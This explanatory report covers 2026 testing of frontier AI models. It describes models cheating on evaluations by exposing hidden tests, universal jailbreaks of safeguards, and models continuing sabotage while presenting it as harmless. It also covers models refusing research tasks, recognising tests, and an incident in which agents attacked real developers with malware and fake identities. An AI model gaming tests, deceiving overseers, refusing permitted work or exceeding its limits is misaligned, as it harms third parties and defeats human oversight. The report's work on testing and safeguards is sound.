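Reading the model's reasoning also misses many cases of cheating. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases. A model may also think about the rules and still break them. In one run, Sol questioned whether using an interface would break the rules, then chose a different forbidden action.

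Testers can prevent some cheating by cutting off the model's internet access, which the network recommends for any task that doesn't need it. But real attackers have internet access, so a test without it is less realistic. Leaving it on can also put outsiders at risk, as the July 2026 incident at AISI showed.

### One model, three estimates

Even when testers catch the cheating, they have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR set the model more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR aimed to estimate the length of task that Sol could complete half the time.

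METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some trial submissions, Sol included code that revealed the task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its ability then depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
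|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Suppose a model tries a long task ten times. It succeeds three times without cheating, fails three times without cheating and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if the testers count cheating as failure, 50% if they discard those runs and 70% if they count them as successes. The task could therefore be longer than the model's 50% horizon, equal to it or shorter, depending on how the testers treat cheating.

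METR normally counts cheating as failure. This avoids giving credit for answers obtained by cheating, but it may understate a model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Discarding the runs is a compromise, but in this case it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which helps to explain the very wide interval. It could also overstate the ability of a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck.

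METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Transformer pointed out that the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is equivalent to nearly seven working weeks. METR still concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores shared by OpenAI that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's main test could no longer support it, and some of the evidence came from Sol's developer.

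### What the international network has agreed

METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Small choices like these matter even when a model follows the rules. Members of the international network found this in their first joint exercise, in November 2024, and NIST gives the first finding as "Small methodological differences can have a large impact." The differences included the exact version of the benchmark or model, the precision of the stored weights, the hardware, the limit on answer length, the prompts, the agent design and the scoring method. Two institutes could therefore test what they both call the same model on the same benchmark and get different scores without either making a mistake.

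The network held a second exercise in February 2025 and a third, on agents, in July 2025. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants in the third exercise, who worked on aligning their methods. The United States isn't among them, although CAISI, the American centre, hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025. CAISI described the meeting's result as a "preliminary consensus" on automated testing, and the network completed its first guide in July 2026.

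The members agreed that testers should decide what to measure before they begin and grade every model's answers by the same criteria. They gave testers more freedom over prompts. Identical prompts make models easier to compare, but a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another, so testers who want to know a model's upper limit may need to adapt the prompts to it. Testers should also run each task several times, because a model's answers can vary even with its randomness set to zero. They should record the model version, the provider, the computing settings and whether the safeguards were on, and keep the full transcripts. The network also recommends using software to search for cheating and having people check a sample of what it finds.

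The guide covers existing automated tests, mainly sets of questions. It doesn't cover tests of agents in any depth, although the members say many of the same practices apply to those tests. This is a large omission for governments' pre-deployment work, since the hacking tests, cyber ranges and self-replication tasks all use agents. The guide also leaves out how to test safeguards and how to interpret results. The members agree that testers should assess whole AI systems and not just the models inside them, but AISI listed how to do this as an open question in February 2026. The members also haven't settled which of the recommended checks testers should do first when they can't do them all.

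## Testing the safeguards that ship with a model

A high score on a hacking or biology test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. The product may still be fairly safe, because testers usually run these tests with the filters off, while most customers get the model with the filters on. A moderately capable model with weak protection could help more criminals than a stronger one with good filters. Testers therefore also need to test the system as the developer plans to release it, to find out how hard it is for someone to get the model to use the dangerous ability.

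UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides protections against misuse into three kinds, not all of which are built into the model. System safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, stop users from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and account bans, keep dangerous people from using the model at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds working over time, for example by paying outsiders who report ways to bypass them.

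### Deciding in advance what is enough

UK AISI proposes five steps for developers. The developer first states what its safeguards must prevent, and against whom. A usage policy that forbids customers to carry out cyber-attacks becomes a testable requirement only when the developer rewrites it as something the safeguards must stop and says which attackers it has in mind. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and plans regular retests. Finally, it explains why the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or at least check it.

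These steps don't settle how much evidence is enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the UK institute, worked through an answer for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one assumes a model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

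The developer sets a limit on the expected harm before it runs the tests, and releases the model only if its estimate falls below that limit. If it set the limit after seeing the results, it could call almost any result acceptable. Seven hours of expert work to defeat a filter, for instance, can sound like a lot or very little. In practice, OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their work with the two governments in 2025 don't include a minimum amount of effort that defeating the safeguards had to take.

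### Effort as a measure

Testers measure how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards. Skilled testers nearly always succeed eventually, so a pass or fail result wouldn't distinguish weak safeguards from strong ones.

In the example safety case, specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to the harm. Members of a red team then try to get the protected model to fulfil them. Graders mark each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they had got the model to fulfil after a given number of hours. If the curve climbs slowly, the tester had to find a new way past the safeguards for each request. A sudden jump suggests a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of requests.

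Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the organisers leave the testers' accounts open and add time to their scores whenever the system would have banned a tester. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. Clymer and colleagues also want testers who are more skilled than the novices they stand in for, who earn large sums for success, and who own no shares in the company.

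The next question is whether the extra effort would put anyone off. Suppose that *a* people a year attempt the harm, that each success causes damage *D*, that *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and that *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The expected harm per year is then:

*a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Safeguards change *p(t)*, the chance of success after time *t*, by slowing people down. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and makes five a day, which takes 20 days with an unprotected model. If getting round the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 60 days as they would have had after 20 without them. How much the risk falls depends on how many people would have given up by then. To estimate the model's own contribution, the developer also subtracts the harm it would expect if nobody had the model.

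A universal jailbreak undermines this calculation, because once someone shares it, the next user may need no extra time. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulated a case in which all protection suddenly failed. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the limit because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month would keep the risk below the limit.

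Those three months come from example settings, and nobody has measured the real figure. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument also fails for harms that need only a few requests or a few days. This is a serious problem for cyber-attacks, since a model can finish in minutes a task that would take an expert hours. They call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and experts would have to estimate several of its inputs, including how many people try each year. The calculation does at least require a developer to write down its guesses so that others can challenge them.

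### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK institute's 2025 Trends Report compares the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. This took 10 minutes on the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. The later system required a new attack and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort.

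This comparison covers two unnamed systems, which may come from different companies, on one of the most heavily defended kinds of request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the difference as a change "between model generations", which makes it sound like a general trend. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers, the time needed to jailbreak the latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours, depending on the provider.

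Protection also varies within a single system. AISI often found safeguards much easier to get past outside biology, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Biological misuse may be easier to block because fewer harmless requests resemble it, whereas in cybersecurity defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing.

More capable models aren't reliably better protected. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition, and found that capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The effort a company puts into its defences seems to matter much more. If a developer improves a model without improving the filter in front of it, the new system may even be easier to attack.

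By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Once jailbroken, the systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The times reported for developing a jailbreak are for experts, and a novice would probably need far longer. But a novice may be able to use a jailbreak that someone else has found, so the seven hours are best read as the time needed to discover it, which only one person has to do.

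### The results for 2026

The results published in 2026 mostly concern cyber-attacks. The institute's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder, and also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps.

OpenAI's next family of models, GPT-5.6, came out in July. According to OpenAI's system card, as relayed by the security blog Penligent, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks didn't seem to reduce the model's hacking ability. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

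OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It also states that the cyber safeguards on Sol, the largest model in the family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. That improvement is compatible with the institute's findings, because a filter can stop far more ordinary misuse than earlier ones and still fail against a skilled attacker.

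Anthropic reported a better result for Claude Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the US government, the UK institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of attempts. The statement doesn't break down those hours by group.

| System | Type of request | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
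| Earlier system in AISI's comparison | Biological | Found in 10 minutes |
| Later system in AISI's comparison | Biological | Found in over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | Found in 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Found in every round, sometimes within hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cyber | None found before launch, in thousands of hours across all testers |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the requests, the testers' access and the definition of success may differ. Fable 5 looks harder to attack than the others, partly because Anthropic deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. A filter that blocked everything would pass any test of this kind, so a bypass result means little without a false-alarm rate.

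*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, reports both the refusal rate and the red-teaming results for a newer version of the company's classifiers. The classifiers refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This standard is demanding for the attacker, because an attack that worked on seven of the questions would have counted as a failure.

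Even 1,700 hours without success is weaker evidence than it may seem. If skilled attackers found such a jailbreak at random, once every *H* hours on average, the chance of finding none in 1,700 hours would be e^(−1700/*H*). That chance is 5% when *H* is about 570, so the test can't rule out an average of 600 hours. A hundred equally skilled people could put in 600 hours of work in a single day. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

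### What developers repaired

Finding a weakness before criminals do is useful even if other weaknesses remain. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described the changes they made after tests by the two governments.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two quite different projects. In one, CAISI, the American centre, looked for security flaws that an outsider could use to attack customers of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and other software on a customer's behalf. CAISI found two new flaws. It first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker, then worked out how to get past those protections about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated the customer on other websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI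 had studied the product before its launch but attacked the released version, so this wasn't strictly a pre-deployment finding.

The other project concerned biological misuse. The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again, with the teams meeting roughly once a week. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to retrain classifiers, change how it enforced its policies, and correct settings that had let harmful material past the filters.

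By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and set off many alarms while developing it. On the public service, those alarms would probably have led to a ban, but OpenAI had turned off account bans for the tests. The institute also had help that a criminal wouldn't get, including the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. Some of the weaknesses would therefore have been much harder for anyone else to find. OpenAI reports the institute's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, but gives no before-and-after times.

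Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several kinds of weakness that the two governments found in its classifiers for models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched some of these individually. One universal jailbreak exposed a more basic fault, so the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks. This is probably the most valuable result in either account, because a patch for one attack may not stop a slightly different one.

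Both accounts come from companies with an interest in showing that cooperation works. CAISI has confirmed that its research led the companies to make concrete security improvements, but neither government has published the full list of faults or shown which ones remain.

### A bypass three days after release

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. The bypass was narrow. It got the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

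Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, because every other model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the earlier tests had not missed what they were mainly looking for, but they still failed to prevent a crisis over a kind of bypass that Anthropic had expected people to find.

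Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

Part of the difficulty was that companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass is. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun drafting one. Their proposal would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon bypass would presumably score low on what it adds to existing tools. The institute usually measures hours of expert effort, which mainly reflect how easily someone could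 find a bypass.

Testing before launch could not have covered everyone who later tried to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Government testers have limited time and a particular set of skills, and they often test a version that the developer is still changing. Clymer and colleagues recommend that the red team continue for months after release, watch for jailbreaks that other people share or sell, and buy them if necessary. OpenAI has said it will keep running its automated attacks on GPT-5.6 while the model is in use, and Anthropic now keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses.

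## Testing whether a model keeps to its instructions

Propensity tests examine whether a model causes harm that nobody asked for. Testers give it a legitimate task in a situation where misconduct is possible, and count how often misconduct occurs. Jailbreak tests instead measure how well a system resists people who want its help in causing harm.

### Why inclination is harder to measure than ability

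Testers in a capability evaluation try as hard as they can to get a model to perform a task, and a single success shows that it has the ability. Too much prompting would invalidate a propensity test, because a model that breaks a rule on request has only followed an instruction.

The result also depends heavily on the situation. A model might never cut corners on a task it can finish but often do so on one it can't, so testers can't measure the rate of misconduct in one situation and apply it to all others. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, from November 2025, calls finding out whether models will misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what they can do.

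Tests can easily miss rare misconduct. Even if a model shows no misconduct in 300 independent runs, its true rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company whose agents did 10,000 similar tasks a day would have about 100 incidents a day. The 1% bound applies only to tasks like those in the test.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

The UK institute's main propensity tests concern research inside AI companies. These companies already use their models to help with research, including work on making later models safe. A model that secretly did this work badly could leave its successors less safe without the staff noticing.

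The November 2025 post covered three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, gave a fuller account and added OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model played a research assistant at a leading AI company. The researchers varied four features of the scenario:

- the aim of the research, such as weakening a model's tendency to preserve itself, or simply improving its mathematics
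- the type of work, such as writing training data or choosing a monitor for the company's products
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the model worked alone or with a user.

The set-up imitated a research assistant working inside Anthropic. Another AI model, the evaluator, followed a written scenario, played the user and made up the output of the assistant's tools. If the tested model refused or remarked that this might be a test, the evaluator could rewind the conversation and try a different approach. The institute built the set-up on Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic.

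An AI grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms, mostly cases in which the model had a reasonable explanation for imperfect work. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models, though they couldn't completely rule out that some of the odd behaviour was attempted sabotage. The finding is weaker for GPT-5 because they didn't have access to its full reasoning.

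Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused to help. They objected to the direction of some research, saying for example that self-preservation could be valid in certain circumstances. They also objected to taking part in their own training, or to making broad changes without human approval. However, the overall refusal rate was the same whether or not the research would change the tested model itself, so self-protection probably wasn't the main reason.

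An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because the researcher knows about it, but it would still be a problem for a company that relied on the model for safety work. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 once refused to help the institute's staff format text for the same study because the research involved deception.

The test itself may have caused some refusals. The evaluator had instructions to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made a harmless task objectionable. For example, it changed a task about improving mathematics into one about teaching models to do pupils' homework for them. When the researchers removed those instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but the Opus 4.5 snapshot refused slightly more often.

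By April 2026 the institute had expanded the suite to 297 scenarios, all of which had the models working alone. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Again, none of the four sabotaged the research unprompted. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also almost never refused, a clear change from the models of the previous autumn.

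### Picking up sabotage that has already begun

The April tests added a harder situation. The institute used a separate model to write realistic records of an assistant reasoning about sabotage and beginning to carry it out. It cut each record off partway through and presented it to the tested model as that model's own history. The tested model could then report and correct the problem, or carry on with the sabotage.

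| Model | Actively continued the sabotage | Of those cases, reasoning and output didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | None to measure |

The last column shows how often the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work to the user as harmless. AISI measured this only when the history it gave the model also contained reasoning about sabotage. The 65% is a share of the few cases in which Mythos Preview continued the sabotage. AISI doesn't know what caused the difference between the models.

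This situation could come up in practice, because a company may use several models on one project and one could take over another's work. But the results are weaker evidence of what a model would start by itself. Language models tend to continue in the manner of the text they are given, and some of the 7% may reflect that tendency, though Opus 4.7's result shows that a model can avoid it. It is not yet known whether models that continue sabotage are also more likely to start it.

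### When a model recognises the test

All these results have the same weakness. A model that can tell a test from real work, an ability called evaluation awareness, might behave well only in the test.

Souly and colleagues measured this by searching each model's reasoning and answers for unprompted remarks about a possible test, then having people check the results. The Opus 4.5 snapshot made such remarks in 12.7% of cases when it didn't reason in writing first and 17.1% when it did. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. The researchers found none from GPT-5, but they couldn't see its full reasoning and it writes little while using tools, so this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test.

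They also asked the models directly. In one version, a model saw two records and picked the one more likely to come from a test. In the other, it finished a task and then judged whether that task had been a test. These questions measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but it may not consider the possibility unprompted.

A model's remark that it may be in a test doesn't show that it acted on the idea. Models often raised the possibility and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It calls written reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model "metagaming". If the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming".

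When a model doesn't mention being tested, that is not good evidence that it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

If a model can tell when it is being tested, the results could greatly understate how often it would misbehave in real use. Suppose a model would sabotage 10% of real tasks of a certain kind, but recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Testers would see sabotage in only 0.5% of their runs, a twentieth of the true rate, and would have about a 23% chance of seeing none in 297 runs. If the model recognised every test, they would never see any, however many runs they did. No published result shows that these models behave like this, but clean results alone can't rule it out.

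Awareness of being tested can also raise the measured rate of violations. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack targets it would leave alone if it believed they were real people, so testers can't treat the measured rate as a minimum.

### Making tests harder to recognise

The institute addresses this mainly by making the tests more realistic. In the original version of Petri, the evaluator sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or gave obviously fake computer output. The researchers therefore studied how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, communicates with the company's servers, and copied the agent's tools and instructions.

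To check how convincing the simulated environment was, the researchers used it to rerun real tasks from their own use of Claude Code. Most models did worse than chance at telling the simulated records from the real ones. The best, the Opus 4.5 snapshot, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulation was therefore quite convincing, at least for ordinary programming work.

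When asked, all four models tested in April 2026 could still reliably distinguish the sabotage scenarios from ordinary use, because a request to alter another model's values is unusual whatever the computer looks like. Souly and colleagues think some of this may be unavoidable, since companies probably don't yet give models such sensitive work. If companies did, a model would be equally suspicious of these tasks in real use, and the test would again be a fair sample of its behaviour. That argument seems right, but it doesn't help testers who want to know how models would handle a kind of work before companies give it to them.

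Rewinding the conversation also leaves fewer remarks about testing in the final version. Part of this reduction may come from selecting versions in which the evaluator failed to spot the model's suspicion, though Souly and colleagues expect this effect to be small for current models.

An agent can also learn a lot from the environment it runs in. In April 2026, the institute put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sealed environment on its research platform. According to AISI, OpenClaw identified the institute by name despite initial countermeasures, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

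Another way to check a propensity test is to try it on models known to misbehave. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and tested whether the company's pre-release audit would catch them. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. But the researchers hadn't trained the three models to hide what they were doing. Testers did much worse in the UK institute's exercise on sandbagging, where the models did hide their behavior.

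### The July 2026 incident

The most serious misconduct the institute has seen occurred in a test of hacking ability. Its staff were comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, and tested seven models on them in 122 runs. As usual in the institute's cyber tests, the developers' classifiers were off, and the agents had internet access so they could download tools.

On the morning of 28 July, the security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop code. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August, when another testing organisation reported cases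 of its own, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, across 10 runs between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
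| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs. That rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would do so again, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and account details for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents used them.

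In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that other people rely on. It had mistaken two real developers for part of the exercise because of coincidental matches in names and web addresses, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent submitted code with hidden malware to their project. It then created fake identities, including a supposedly independent reviewer who vouched for the code, and used them to pressure the person who approved changes. It also sent people messages and files designed to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code.

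When another GitHub user publicly pointed out that the code was malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing and submitted a new malicious version, which it described as a fix for an accident. The developer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only the caution of those involved prevented it.

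Sol's two actions were less personal. It opened accounts with outside internet services and put a server containing attack code online, but the attack didn't work.

None of the agents broke out of their test environment or attacked the institute's own systems. Staff had deliberately given them access to the internet and hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to use forbidden methods, but this can't explain every attack, since agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

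### What the October analysis found

The institute couldn't say at first how far Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. According to iTnews, the agent reasoned that GitHub was likely "genuinely real" but still treated the two developers as part of the exercise. Those conclusions could both have been true, because testers could have put fake developers on a real website. But the assumption that the developers were fake was also convenient, since it removed a reason not to go ahead with the attack.

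On 23 October, the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis. The institute's researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of what the agent had done so far. They then either let it continue or asked it whether an attack would be harmful, as The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* explains. They also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

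The edits didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Mythos 5 often agreed that an attack would cause harm and then carried it out anyway. In its reasoning, it tended to mistake real targets for simulated ones and hardly ever considered the harm. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one, which a model that was simply bad at telling them apart should sometimes have done.

The institute calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model continue with its approach. It saw more of this in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models. The term describes a pattern in what the model writes and doesn't require human motives. The finding weakens the most reassuring explanation of the incident, that Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake and would have stopped if someone had corrected it.

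Anthropic replayed the incident from a point in the transcript after the agent had already failed at its intended task. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83% doesn't apply to new runs, because the replays began after that failure. But the other models mostly avoided the attack from the same starting point, which suggests that the situation alone doesn't explain it.

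This kind of reasoning also makes a model harder to supervise, because a monitor that reads it may find a harmless explanation for a harmful action. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports this problem from the institute's analysis. Anthropic replied that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Both claims could be true if those systems also examine the model's actions.

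### Changes to the test environment

Before the incident, the institute had accepted the risk of open internet access because earlier models hadn't caused similar problems. It admitted that it hadn't reconsidered that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no system for monitoring tests as they ran, so it learned of the attack only from a general security alarm.

In August the institute promised to make staff justify internet access each time and to add finer controls on what an agent could reach. New monitoring would flag or block forbidden actions during a test, and staff would check that each task was correctly specified and could be solved within the rules. The institute also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour and planned an independent review with METR. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

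The institute turned off internet access for its later cyber tests, although this made them less realistic. Setup errors could still occur. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, on a harder range, a misconfiguration gave both models more access to the simulated company's internal systems than the institute had intended. Because internet access was off, the mistake affected the result but put no one outside the test at risk.

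### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated version of the incident

The institute also used what it had learned to build a new propensity test, which it ran on GPT-6 Astra before release. The model received a summary of earlier failed attempts at a hacking task, as Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes. It could not reach the real internet, but it could reach simulated outside projects and their simulated maintainers. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

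Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results that the institute published on 28 September:

| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack | Asked for permission before attacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | Often |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Never |

Astra created fake identities, deceived the simulated developers and posted comments from false accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. When it asked for permission, it received an automatic reply saying to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

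The article's headline slightly overstates the main result. The institute reran the test and stated more clearly that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still completed some attacks on outside targets, which Help Net Security describes as occasional without giving a rate. Clearer rules may therefore help a good deal, but they didn't prevent every attack.

The percentages also reflect both a model's inclination to attack and its ability, because they count only completed attacks. A less capable model might try just as often and fail. Astra is a much better hacker than Sol, so some of the difference between 29.2% and 6.3% may come from skill. Counting attempts would separate inclination from ability more clearly.

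This may help explain why OpenAI could describe Astra as better aligned than Sol. A model can behave better than its predecessor on most tasks but worse on a few important ones. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol. Those tasks represent everyday work, while the institute chose a situation in which another model had already misbehaved.

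Astra's system card reportedly contains a different count, 60 of 499, or about 12%. Since 29.2% of 499 would be about 146, the two figures can't describe the same outcome in the same set of runs. OpenAI first published the card 25 days before the institute's results came out. The institute may have tested a different version of the model, changed the scenarios, or counted something else as an attack. Unless the two sets of runs turn out to match, the figures don't establish a rise from 12% to 29%, and neither can be used to correct the other.

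### From simulated to real conduct

The institute considers simulation awareness the main limitation of the Astra results. The model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that its surroundings were fake. The 29.2% figure would be too high for the real world if the model attacked only because it thought nobody would get hurt, and too low if it held back because it suspected a test.

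The evidence on Mythos 5 makes the first possibility less comforting. That model attacked real people, and didn't stop when the institute's researchers told it that its target was real. A model can also be wrong about whether its target is real. Between April and July 2026, Claude models reached real organisations' systems during hacking tests, after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic found four such incidents and traced them to a configuration error by the partner that had built the tests. A model that behaves well only towards targets it believes are real offers little protection when it mistakes a real target for a simulated one.

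But the simulations don't show how often Astra would attack real software in ordinary use. The testers had turned off safeguards OpenAI designed to block this behaviour, and each run began after several failures. The institute concluded only that it was "possible" the model could attempt such an attack outside a simulation, which seems about the most the evidence can support.

Simulations based on past incidents are also unlikely to reveal new kinds of misconduct, and the institute calls finding these an urgent, unsolved problem. Short tests before release may not be enough to find them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use by staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues from this case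 that developers should keep testing before release, but rely mainly on releasing models in stages and monitoring their use.

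## What a test result can and cannot show

Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in three runs out of ten. The people deciding on its launch want to know whether it is safe to release, but answering that requires assumptions the test can't establish. A week of testing can give fairly good support to a conclusion that needs only one or two such assumptions, but even a test that finds no problems adds little support for a conclusion that needs many.

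| Conclusion | What the test has to show | What testers must establish some other way |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this | One genuine success | The task is close enough to the real thing |
| It does this better than an earlier model | A gap too large to be luck | Both models had equally suitable tools, prompts and budgets |
| It can't do this | Failure on easier tasks | The testers drew out its full ability, and the tasks really are easier for a model |
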